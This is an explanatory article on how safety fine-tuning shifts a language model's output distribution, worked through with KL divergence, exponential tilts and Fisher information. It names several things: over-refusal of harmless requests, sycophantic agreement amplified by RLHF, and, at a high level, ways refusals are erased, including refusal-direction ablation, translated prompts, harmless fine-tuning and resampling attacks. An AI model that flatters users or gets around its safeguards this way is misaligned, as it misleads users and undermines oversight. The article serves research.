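# What Safety Fine-Tuning Changes in a Language Model's Output Distribution: Geometric Accounts

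## What does safety fine-tuning change, and where can the change be measured?

Safety fine-tuning is additional training that makes a language model less likely to help with harmful requests. Developers do it after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It shifts the probabilities of the model's responses, so a model that used to answer a dangerous question most of the time now usually declines, although the old answer still has some probability.

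Researchers have described this shift with tools from geometry, mainly Bregman divergences, which act as directed distances between probability distributions, and Fisher information, which links a small change in a model's parameters to the resulting change in its outputs. Much of the mathematics is exact, but most of the predictions drawn from it have been tested only on small models with public weights.

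Here, the base model is the model just before safety fine-tuning, and the aligned model is the same model just after it. Some researchers start from a model that already follows instructions, while others start from one that has only had pre-training. A model that has only had pre-training can behave very differently from a chatbot. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with executive orders and facts about the calendar. Comparing such a model with its aligned version therefore measures many changes besides those related to safety.

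### From scores to responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 0, 1.10 and 1.79. Their exponentials are about 1, 3 and 6, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all three multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so fine-tuning can make a response very rare but cannot remove it entirely.

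The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a response of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) can therefore define a language model as a conditional distribution that assigns a probability to every possible response for each prompt.

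### How developers train for safety

In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a suitable refusal, and train the model to give the tokens of that refusal higher probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that making refusal examples about 5% of the training mix is often enough for the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

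Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A separate reward model learns to score responses so that the scores reproduce those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a number β times the KL divergence (defined below). Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores wrongly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

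### One prompt, three responses

A model can respond to a harmful prompt in three ways. It can refuse, deflect (for example, by explaining the danger and suggesting something safer), or comply. Deflection is a realistic category. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes training a model on responses that explain why a request is harmful and then redirect the user, instead of flatly refusing. The probabilities below are invented and easy to check by hand.

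| Response | Base model | Aligned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.1 | 2/3 | +1.90 |
| Deflect | 0.3 | 2/9 | −0.30 |
| Comply | 0.6 | 1/9 | −1.69 |

The log-ratio is the log of the aligned model's probability for a response minus the log of the base model's. It is positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The difference between two responses' log-ratios is the log of the factor by which fine-tuning changed the odds between them. Refusing has a log-ratio 3.58 higher than complying, so fine-tuning multiplied the odds of refusal against compliance by exp(3.58), or about 36, from 1 to 6 up to 6 to 1. DPO trains the model to increase this difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each preference pair.

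To get one number for the whole shift, researchers usually average the log-ratios. The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, under P, of log P minus log Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) [log P(y) − log Q(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the example, the two orders give:

- KL(aligned‖base) = ⅔(1.90) + 2/9(−0.30) + 1/9(−1.69) ≈ 1.01 nats
- KL(base‖aligned) = 0.1(−1.90) + 0.3(0.30) + 0.6(1.69) ≈ 0.91 nats

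The results differ because each average weights responses by a different model's frequencies. KL(aligned‖base) uses the aligned model's frequencies, so it is large when fine-tuning has introduced behavior that the base model rarely showed. KL(base‖aligned) uses the base model's frequencies, so it is large when fine-tuning has suppressed something the base model did often. The two figures happen to be close here, but they would diverge if fine-tuning went further. If compliance fell to 1 in 10,000, with refusal and deflection still in a 3-to-1 ratio, KL(aligned‖base) would rise only to 1.46 nats, while KL(base‖aligned) would rise to 5.07. As compliance approaches zero, KL(aligned‖base) levels off at about 1.47, while KL(base‖aligned) grows without limit.

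The literature uses both orders of the KL divergence. The RLHF penalty is KL(aligned‖base). *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the starting model first when measuring how far fine-tuning has moved a model's behavior, so that every fine-tuned version is compared with the same fixed reference. A reported "KL from the reference model" is hard to interpret without knowing the order.

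Each group in the example contains an enormous number of distinct responses. Merging responses into groups can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the divergence over full responses is at least 1.01 nats. The example also covers only one prompt, and a model has a separate distribution for every prompt. Safety training can change the distribution for one prompt a lot and the distribution for a similar prompt very little. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested this with 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe help with none of the English originals, but with 13.7% of the versions translated into other languages. GPT-OSS-20B stayed safe in both cases, but it also refused 31.8% of harmless requests built from the same sentence templates. The 31.8% figure is probably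 too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

### Outputs, weights and activations

The log-ratio measures how fine-tuning changes a model's outputs. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to the same text, with no knowledge of their internals. Researchers can also measure the change in two places inside the model.

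One place to measure the change is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's gives the weight delta. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the name "task vector" for this kind of difference, which can be scaled or added to another model with the same architecture. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) scaled the delta in small models that they had trained on an artificial language. Adding more than the full delta from supervised safety training made the model harder to trick with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), and it still did well on safe inputs. They ran related analyses on the public pre-trained and chat versions of Llama models. That delta isolates safety training less well because it includes everything else Meta did to turn a text predictor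 into a chatbot.

The change can also be measured in the activations, or hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes layer by layer as it turns a prompt into logits. They therefore depend on the prompt as well as the weights. The usual measurement is a direction, found by subtracting the average activation over a set of harmless prompts from the average over a set of harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made this technique prominent by showing that erasing one such direction from a chat model's activations largely stops it from refusing, and that adding the direction makes it refuse harmless instructions. The single direction now looks like a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, with safety refusals lying closer to each other than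 to other refusals, such as those over a missing capability.

A direction of this kind captures a difference between two sets of prompts within one model, so measuring the effect of safety training requires comparing it with the same direction computed in the base model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the direction. The gap was around one standard deviation in models without safety training and roughly four to eight in most instruction-tuned models. These estimates are noisy because each uses 16 pairs of prompts.

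A small change in one of these measurements can accompany a large change in another. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the outputs exactly the same, though the weight delta may be large. The opposite case, where a small weight delta has a large effect, matters more for safety. Jain and colleagues found that safety training changed the weights very little, but enough to split the activations for safe and unsafe prompts into separate clusters.

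An average over outputs can hide many individual changes, and an extreme case comes from pre-training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes perturbing a model's weights by about one part in 100,000 at a sensitive moment, then training for 200 more steps. The average loss on held-out text stayed close to that of an untouched copy, but 35.7% of the model's top predictions and 16.2% of its benchmark answers changed. The further training caused much of the amplification, so the result is weak evidence of what such a perturbation does on its own.

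Activations can also be misleading. One of Messenger's models, a version of Llama fine-tuned to stop refusing, still separated harmful from harmless prompts in its activations as clearly as a normal aligned model, but it complied with nearly all of the harmful ones. Two models that refuse equally often may also do so through different internal mechanisms. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that the choice of method changed how the model computes a refusal.

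Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the mismatch in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* with a formula for how a single layer's output changes. To first order, the output changes because the layer's weights change, its incoming activations change, or both. Keeping one fixed does not limit how much the other can change the output. The formula treats the two as independent, which is correct for a layer in isolation. In a whole network with a fixed prompt, however, the incoming activations can change only if weights in earlier layers change.

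### Rank, singular values and LoRA

The size of a weight delta is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Its structure may be a better guide, and the most common way to describe that structure is by rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. For example, if the weight delta for one tiny layer has rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), its rank is 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other.

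That count hides how lopsided the matrix is. Multiply it by the vector (1, 1) and the result is (2, 2), twice as long as the input. Multiply it by (1, −1), which has the same length, and the result is (0.2, −0.2), one-fifth as long. The singular value decomposition makes this precise. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value:

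ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v are the input directions, which are at right angles to one another, and the vectors u are the corresponding output directions. In the example, the singular values are 2 and 0.2. Keeping only the stronger piece leaves the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which has rank 1 and differs from the original by 0.1 in each entry.

"Low-rank" in this literature nearly always means this sort of approximation, since a real weight delta hardly ever has exactly low rank, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Jain and colleagues count the pieces needed to reach 99% of the sum of squared singular values. In the example, the stronger piece supplies 4 out of 4.04, just over 99%, so the matrix has rank 1 by their rule. Rank is also separate from size, so multiplying the matrix by 1,000 would make the change far bigger without changing its rank.

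A rank-one change affects only the part of a hidden state that lies along its input direction. The approximate matrix sends (1, −1) to zero, so a prompt whose hidden state pointed that way would pass through the layer as if it had not been fine-tuned. If harmful prompts lay along (1, 1) and harmless ones along (1, −1), this one direction would be enough to change how the model handles harmful prompts without affecting harmless ones.

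LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, forces the update to be low-rank during training. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original weight matrix and learn an update of the form BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. In the example, B is a column of two ones and A is a row of two ones, and their product is the rank-one matrix above. This saves nothing in a matrix that small, but a square matrix of width 12,288, as in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one update to it needs only 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task. Their tasks were not safety tasks, and because LoRA restricts the rank, its success does not show what unrestricted safety training does.

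The geometric accounts can be tested on three questions. The first is why the weight change from safety training is so often low-rank, even though training is free to change every weight in any direction. The second is which safety behaviors further fine-tuning undoes most easily, and whether anyone could predict this beforehand. Peng and colleagues note that a few passes over entirely harmless data can erase a model's refusals. The third is which parts of a safety change, if any, carry over between models of different sizes. Their weight matrices have different shapes, so the weight change from one model cannot simply be added to the other.

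## How do Bregman divergences measure the distance between two output distributions?

A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and one of its tangents. Take a function F that curves upward, draw its tangent at a point y, and measure how far F lies above that tangent at another point x:

B_F(x, y) = F(x) − F(y) − ∇F(y)·(x − y)

Here ∇F(y) is the slope of F at y. If x and y are lists of numbers, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The gap is never negative, because a convex function never dips below its tangents, and if F has no straight stretches, the gap is zero only when x = y. If F(x) = x², the formula reduces to (x − y)², the squared distance. Most other functions curve more in some places than in others, so swapping x and y changes the answer. The KL divergence is one of these asymmetric Bregman divergences.

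### Two routes to the KL divergence

Two different choices of F produce the KL divergence. One is negative entropy, F(P) = Σ P log P, applied to the probabilities themselves. Its slope in each entry is log P + 1. Substituting this into the definition, as *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) does, gives:

B_F(P, Q) = Σ P log P − Σ Q log Q − Σ (log Q + 1)(P − Q) = Σ P (log P − log Q)

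The "+1" cancels because P and Q both sum to one. In the three-response example, F is −0.849 at the aligned model and −0.898 at the base model, and the tangent term is −0.961. The divergence is therefore −0.849 + 0.898 + 0.961, or about 1.01 nats, as before.

The other route starts from an exponential family. To build one, pick a starting distribution and some numerical features of each response. Then multiply each response's probability by exp(λ·features) and renormalize. Each choice of the weights λ, known as natural parameters, gives one member of the family. The log of the total used to renormalize is the log-normalizer. Softmax is the simplest case: every token has its own feature, the natural parameters are the logits, and the log-normalizer is, up to a constant:

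A(z) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If one logit rises slightly, A rises at a rate equal to that token's probability, so the slope of A is the whole list of probabilities. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that two members of the same family then satisfy:

KL(p_z‖p_z′) = A(z′) − A(z) − p_z·(z′ − z) = B_A(z′, z)

The arguments have swapped places because KL(P‖Q) averages under P. P's probabilities are the slope of A at P's logits, so the tangent has to touch A there. In the example, the base model has logits 0, 1.10 and 1.79, whose exponentials sum to 10. The aligned model has logits 1.79, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials sum to 9. The base model's log-normalizer is therefore larger by log 10 − log 9, or 0.105, and subtracting the tangent term of −0.905 gives 1.01 again.

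Any convex function generates a Bregman divergence, so choosing KL requires justification. One reason is that merging response categories never raises KL, whereas it can raise squared distance, another Bregman divergence. Merging deflection and compliance into one category, "does not refuse", lowers the KL between the base and aligned models from 1.01 to 0.93 but raises their squared distance from 0.57 to 0.64. Squared distance therefore makes the models look further apart when less is known about their responses. The other f-divergences, which are measures built from the ratios P/Q, also never increase under merging. *Information Measures* (2014) completes a proof that KL is, up to a constant factor, the only divergence that is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence.

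### Two coordinate systems and two straight lines

The three probabilities in the example sum to one, so two numbers specify a distribution. These can be natural coordinates, such as the log-odds of refusing and of deflecting, each against complying. The natural coordinates are (−1.79, −0.69) for the base model and (1.79, 0.69) for the aligned model. The two numbers can also be mean coordinates, the average values of the features. Here, those are the probabilities of refusing and deflecting, which are (0.1, 0.3) for the base model and (0.667, 0.222) for the aligned model.

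The slope of the log-normalizer converts natural coordinates into mean coordinates, and the slope of its Legendre dual converts them back. For softmax, the dual is negative entropy. *Statistical exponential families* (Nielsen and Garcia, 2011) gives the general rule that a convex function and its dual generate the same divergence with the arguments reversed. This is why both routes led to 1.01.

Each coordinate system has its own straight lines, so there are two ways to go halfway from the base model to the aligned model.

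| Response | Base model | Aligned model | Halfway in log-probabilities | Halfway in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.100 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| Deflect | 0.300 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| Comply | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.356 |

Averaging the two models' probabilities gives the output distribution of a system that flips a coin for each prompt to choose which model answers. In this example, averaging their log-probabilities and renormalizing instead gives a uniform distribution, because the aligned model's log-odds are the base model's with the signs reversed.

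The two midpoints are similar here, but they differ more when one model almost never gives a particular response. Suppose again that the aligned model complied only once in 10,000 times and still refused three times as often as it deflected. The coin-flipping system would comply 30% of the time, and the log-probability midpoint only 1.4%.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by proving that each midpoint minimizes an average KL divergence. The log-probability midpoint is the distribution R that minimizes the average of KL(R‖base) and KL(R‖aligned). This average heavily penalizes giving probability to outputs that either model almost never produces, so the midpoint acts like a logical AND. The other midpoint is the distribution R that minimizes the average of KL(base‖R) and KL(aligned‖R). This average penalizes giving little probability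 to outputs that either model often produces, so the midpoint acts like a logical OR.

The same pattern appeared in real models, though the lines ran between two contexts in one model instead of between two models. In a language model, the OR line kept both "Paris" and "Berlin" as likely next tokens, while the AND line suppressed both and favored words that fit either context, such as "the" and "called".

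The choice of coordinates also affected how cleanly a model could be edited. Shifting the final hidden state of the open model Gemma-3-4B pushed it from English words towards French ones, whether the shift was made directly, in natural coordinates, or by changing the state's mean coordinates. However, the direct shift raised the probability of unrelated tokens more.

### A path between any two models

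The log-probability line does not have to stop at the aligned model. Every point on it has the form

p_t(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(t · log-ratio(y))

with the base model at t = 0, the uniform midpoint at t = ½ and the aligned model at t = 1. At t = 2, which applies the same change twice, the model refuses 96% of the time and complies 0.4% of the time. The probability line cannot go that far, since compliance would become negative just past t = 1.2. Moving along the log-probability line is also different from scaling the weight delta, as Jain and colleagues did, because a network's logits do not change in proportion to its weights.

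The formula describes an exponential family with a single feature, the log-ratio. Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) call this kind of family a likelihood ratio exponential family in *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*. The feature's average, the mean coordinate, rises steadily from −0.91 at the base model to 1.01 at the aligned model. The absolute values of these two numbers are the KL divergences between the models, one in each direction.

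Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020) emphasize in *All in the Exponential Family* that neither endpoint has to belong to a special class of distributions. The two models only need the same support, which means any response possible under one is possible under the other. Softmax guarantees this.

Such a path therefore exists for every kind of fine-tuning, including training that makes a model more dangerous. It is one-dimensional only because its single feature contains everything that changed, so its existence is not evidence that safety training makes a simple or low-rank change.

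### Splitting a change into parts

KL divergence behaves more like a squared length than a length. It is 0.24 nats from the base model to the uniform midpoint and 0.25 nats from there to the aligned model. These add up to 0.49 nats, about half of the direct divergence of 1.01, just as two half-steps have half the total squared length of one full step. For the same reason, adding up the KL divergences of successive training stages does not give the divergence between the first model and the last.

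Dymetman gives the exact relation. If P and R belong to the same exponential family and Q is any distribution, then

KL(Q‖R) = KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖R) + (μ_Q − μ_P)·(λ_P − λ_R)

where μ is the average value of the features and λ the natural parameters. The last term plays the part of the cosine term in the law of cosines. When it is zero, the triangle has a right angle and the formula becomes a Pythagorean theorem for KL.

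A right angle appears whenever P is the cheapest way to meet a constraint on an average. Suppose a developer wants the base model to comply only 1/9 of the time and to change as little as possible otherwise. Many distributions meet that target, and the one with the smallest KL from the base model is (2/9, 6/9, 1/9) for refuse, deflect and comply. To get it, divide the base model's probability of complying by 12 and renormalize, which leaves refusal and deflection in their original ratio of 1 to 3. Call this the minimal model:

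- KL(minimal‖base) ≈ 0.52 nats
- KL(aligned‖minimal) ≈ 0.49 nats
- KL(aligned‖base) ≈ 1.01 nats

The parts add up exactly because the log-ratio between the minimal and base models takes one value for complying and another for everything else. Its average depends only on how often a model complies, so it is 0.52 nats under both the aligned and minimal models. This first part of the divergence comes from reduced compliance. The remaining 0.49 nats comes from the aligned model's preference for refusing over deflecting, which the compliance target did not require.

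The split depends on which constraint comes first. If the developer first required refusal two-thirds of the time, the closest distribution to the starting model would be (2/3, 1/9, 2/9), at a divergence of 0.93 nats. Moving from there to the aligned model would add only 0.08 nats. The theorem holds exactly in both cases, but the share of the change due to compliance is defined only after someone fixes the features and their order.

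In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) apply the theorem to language models. Their constraints can apply to every output, such as requiring all texts to be about sports, or to the outputs as a group, such as requiring half to mention a female character. They sample from the original model, reweight the samples, and adjust the natural parameters until the averages reach their targets. This specifies the distribution that meets the constraints with the smallest divergence from the original model, but it does not provide a model that can generate from that distribution, so they train a second model to approximate it. A fine-tuned model can therefore miss the target distribution even when that distribution is specified exactly.

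The theorem also covers an outright ban. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, of all distributions that always obey a rule, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model is the original model conditioned on obeying the rule. For a ban on compliance, that distribution is (1/4, 3/4, 0), and its KL divergence from the original is −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats. A softmax model can get arbitrarily close to this distribution but never reach it.

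Of all the models made by reweighting only compliance, the minimal model is the closest to the aligned model, as measured by KL(aligned‖model). A researcher could find it by matching the aligned model's compliance rate, without knowing the rest of the aligned distribution. Bec, Le Corre and Garivier (2026) prove in *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* that KL is the only smooth f-divergence for which this works, whatever the choice of features.

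### Fisher information

For very small changes, the difference between the two orders of KL disappears. Let θ be any parameters that determine a distribution, and let δ be a small change in them. Expanding the log-probability gives:

log p(y; θ+δ) ≈ log p(y; θ) + δ·s(y) + ½ δᵀH(y)δ

Here s(y) is the slope of the log-probability and H(y) its curvature. KL(p_θ‖p_θ+δ) is minus the average of the last two terms. The slope averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one, so a small gain for some responses has to be a loss for others. Differentiating that sum a second time shows that the average of H is minus the average of ssᵀ. This leaves:

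KL(p_θ‖p_θ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ I(θ) δ, where I(θ) is the average of s(y)s(y)ᵀ

The matrix I(θ) is the Fisher information, which in an exponential family is the curvature of the log-normalizer. For a small step, the gap between a curve and its tangent is about half the curvature times the squared step. The Fisher information for a single logit is p(1 − p), so raising the base model's refusal logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of about ½ × 0.09 × 0.01, or 0.00045 nats. The exact figure is 0.00046. The same increase in the compliance logit gives 0.0012 nats, over twice as much, because the model's probability of complying is closer to one half.

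*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the formula by making small changes to the activations of 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It predicted the resulting KL divergence in 99 cases, using Fisher information carried back from the outputs to the activations. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

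Safety fine-tuning can make much larger changes than these. For the whole step from base to aligned model in the example, the formula gives 0.63 nats when it uses the Fisher information at the base model, but the true KL(base‖aligned) is 0.91 nats. Fisher information describes small changes well, so an account that uses it for a finished safety edit needs evidence that the edit was small enough.

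### Why outputs have a natural geometry and activations do not

A Riemannian metric measures the lengths of small changes and the angles between them. Fisher information can serve as one, but there are many others. In *Cramér–Rao Type Bounds for Generalized Exponential Families*, Dhadumia and Kumar (2026) derive a metric from each Bregman divergence in a broad class. Squared distance, for example, gives the ordinary Euclidean metric. Nikolai Chentsov proved that only the Fisher metric passes a natural test.

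The test uses distinctions that carry no information. Suppose that in both models, half of all refusals begin with "Sorry". Counting these as a separate kind of refusal doesn't help identify which model produced a response, so it should not affect the distance between the models. Under the Euclidean metric, this split halves refusal's contribution to the squared length. Under the Fisher metric, the squared length is the sum of (dp)²/p, where dp is a small change in each probability p. The split halves both dp and p for refusal, which gives two terms that add up to the original one.

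According to Chentsov's theorem, as stated in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017), the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to an overall scale, that passes every test of this kind on all models with finitely many outcomes. Later versions, including Dowty's, extend the result to infinite sets of outcomes under various conditions. The finite version is enough for a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length. Chentsov worked with strictly positive probabilities (*The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric*, 2013), which softmax produces.

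Activations have no equivalent of this theorem. Picozzi points out that multiplying a hidden layer's activations by any invertible matrix, then undoing the multiplication later in the network, leaves every output unchanged. The multiplication can arbitrarily stretch the distances between activations and change the angles between directions. Claims about activation geometry, such as the finding that directions for different safety refusals lie close together, therefore depend partly on the coordinates in which a model happened to be trained.

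Picozzi compared ten independently trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he measured the distances between its responses to a common set of contexts, then checked whether these distances ranked the pairs of contexts in the same order across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for Fisher distances between next-token distributions and 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. Some of the agreement in outputs is unsurprising, since all the models learned to predict similar text. He did not compare aligned models with their base models, so the result does not show that safety training changes different models in the same way.

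Activation measurements can still be useful, because the usual training algorithms work in a model's actual coordinates, and rescaling those coordinates would change what the model learned next. A direction with no special status in the geometry of outputs may therefore matter a great deal to further fine-tuning.

### What the geometry leaves open

The results above hold for any two distributions with the same support, so we can rely on them to calculate divergences, but we can't use them alone to predict anything about safety training. In the example, the measure in the RLHF penalty, which averages under the new model, gives 1.01 nats for moving from the base model to the aligned one and 0.91 nats for moving back. This difference doesn't show that safety is slightly easier to remove than to add, because nothing in the geometry links nats to training steps, examples or computing power. The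 divergence might be large after training on a few harmless examples and almost zero after a great deal of training.

The geometry also doesn't determine where training will end up. The minimal model, at a divergence of 0.52 nats from the base model, would be enough for a developer who only wanted less compliance, but whether training finds it depends on what the training rewards and how well the optimizer works. The most common assumption is that training optimally balances a reward against a KL penalty. Under that assumption, the aligned model is an exponential tilt of the base model in a direction set by the reward.

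## What does training with a KL penalty do to the output distribution?

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖base)

Here π is a distribution over responses, r(y) is the reward for response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could choose any distribution, this problem would have exactly one solution, which can be found in a few lines of algebra.

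### Deriving the exponential tilt

Multiply each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and renormalize. The result is an exponential tilt of the base model:

π*(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ base(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log base(y) + log Z]. Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the base terms cancel, which leaves:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

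The first term is the same for every π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. The tilt π* is therefore the unique optimum, and any other model's objective value is lower by β times that model's KL divergence from the tilt.

The aligned model in the three-response example is such an optimum. Suppose the rewards are 2 ln 6 (about 3.58) for refusing, 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) for deflecting and 0 for complying, with β = 1. Their exponentials are 36, 4 and 1. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 3.6, 1.2 and 0.6, and dividing by their total, 5.4, gives the aligned model's probabilities of 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9.

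This model has an average reward of 2.70 and a penalty of 1.01, so its score is 1.69, which is log 5.4. The base model has no penalty, but its average reward is only 0.77, so its score is lower by 0.91, which is the KL(base‖aligned) found earlier. A model that always refused would get the full reward of 3.58, but its penalty would be 2.30, leaving a score of 1.28. Some compliance is therefore optimal here, even though complying has the lowest reward.

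### What β controls

Raising β to 2 halves every exponent. The factors become 6, 2 and 1, the three products are all 0.6, and the optimum is the uniform distribution, which is halfway between the base and aligned models in log-probabilities. Changing β moves the optimum along the log-probability line through these two models, with t = 1/β. As β approaches zero, the probability of the highest-reward response approaches 1, and as β grows, the optimum approaches the base model.

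As β falls, the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of a particular response can rise and then fall. A response becomes more likely while its reward is above the model's current average, and less likely once the average is higher. Deflecting has a reward of 1.39, above the base model's average of 0.77, so its probability initially rises from 30%. At β = 2 it is 33%, but the average reward has reached 1.66, so lowering β further makes deflection less likely, and at β = 1 its probability is 22%. Weak safety training can therefore encourage a middling response that stronger training with the same reward would suppress.

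### Reading a reward off two models

The formula for the tilt also works in reverse:

log-ratio(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

In the example, the log-ratios 1.90, −0.30 and −1.69 are the three rewards minus 1.69. The subtracted amount is the same for every response to a given prompt but varies between prompts. Log-ratios can therefore be used to rank responses to the same prompt by reward, but not to compare rewards across prompts.

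DPO relies on this relation. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, in which people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With the rewards above, they would prefer refusal to compliance 36 times out of 37. The unknown constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so DPO can replace the difference in rewards with β times the difference in log-ratios and fit the language model directly to people's choices. Researchers call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward.

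An implicit reward, like the log-probability path, exists for any two models with the same support, even if nobody used a reward to train them. The two models do not determine β either, since doubling both β and the reward leaves the tilt unchanged. Describing an aligned model as a tilt of its base model is therefore a testable prediction only if the reward and β are fixed before training. Experiments are also needed to test whether further fine-tuning inverts the tilt and whether the same log-ratio would make a different model safer.

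### No response disappears

Like softmax, the tilt never reduces a probability to zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a bound on the change. If all rewards lie between −B and B, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2B/β). The rewards in the example span 3.58, so the bound is a factor of 36, while compliance became 5.4 times rarer.

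The remaining probability matters when a user can try again. If the aligned model complies one time in nine, ten independent attempts have a 69% chance of producing at least one compliant answer. Balashankar and colleagues study this kind of attack, in which someone samples many responses and keeps the most harmful. They prove that the best model for any such sampling procedure is still a tilt of the base model, but with a transformed reward. Their transformations for this attack and for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-reward of N responses, improved win rates against the base model by up to 3–8%.

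### How other behaviors shift

Training with a KL penalty can also change behavior that the reward was never meant to affect. Let g(y) be any numerical property of a response. Its average under the tilt is the base model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's average of g gives:

change in the average of g = Cov_base(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance under the base model is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Suppose refusals are 20 words long, deflections 100 and compliant answers 300. The base model's responses then average 212 words and the aligned model's 69. The average falls because the shorter responses had higher rewards, even though the reward did not measure length.

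Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If g is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user, the formula becomes:

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here p is the base model's rate of agreement, and the two m's are the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting responses. Agreement increases exactly when m_agree is the larger of the two. If the base model nearly always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and agreement can increase substantially only if agreeing responses receive far higher rewards than correcting ones.

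When β is large, the group with the higher average reward becomes more likely. When β is small, a few extreme rewards can reverse this. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 5. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at β = 1, m is 2.5 for agreeing responses and 2.7 for corrections, so agreement falls. Weakening the penalty to β = ½ raises m to 221 for agreeing responses and 7.4 for corrections, so the same reward now increases sycophantic agreement.

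Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreement on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to select more strongly for high rewards. As N rose, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. This supports the predicted direction of change, although best-of-N selects among finished responses and does not train the model.

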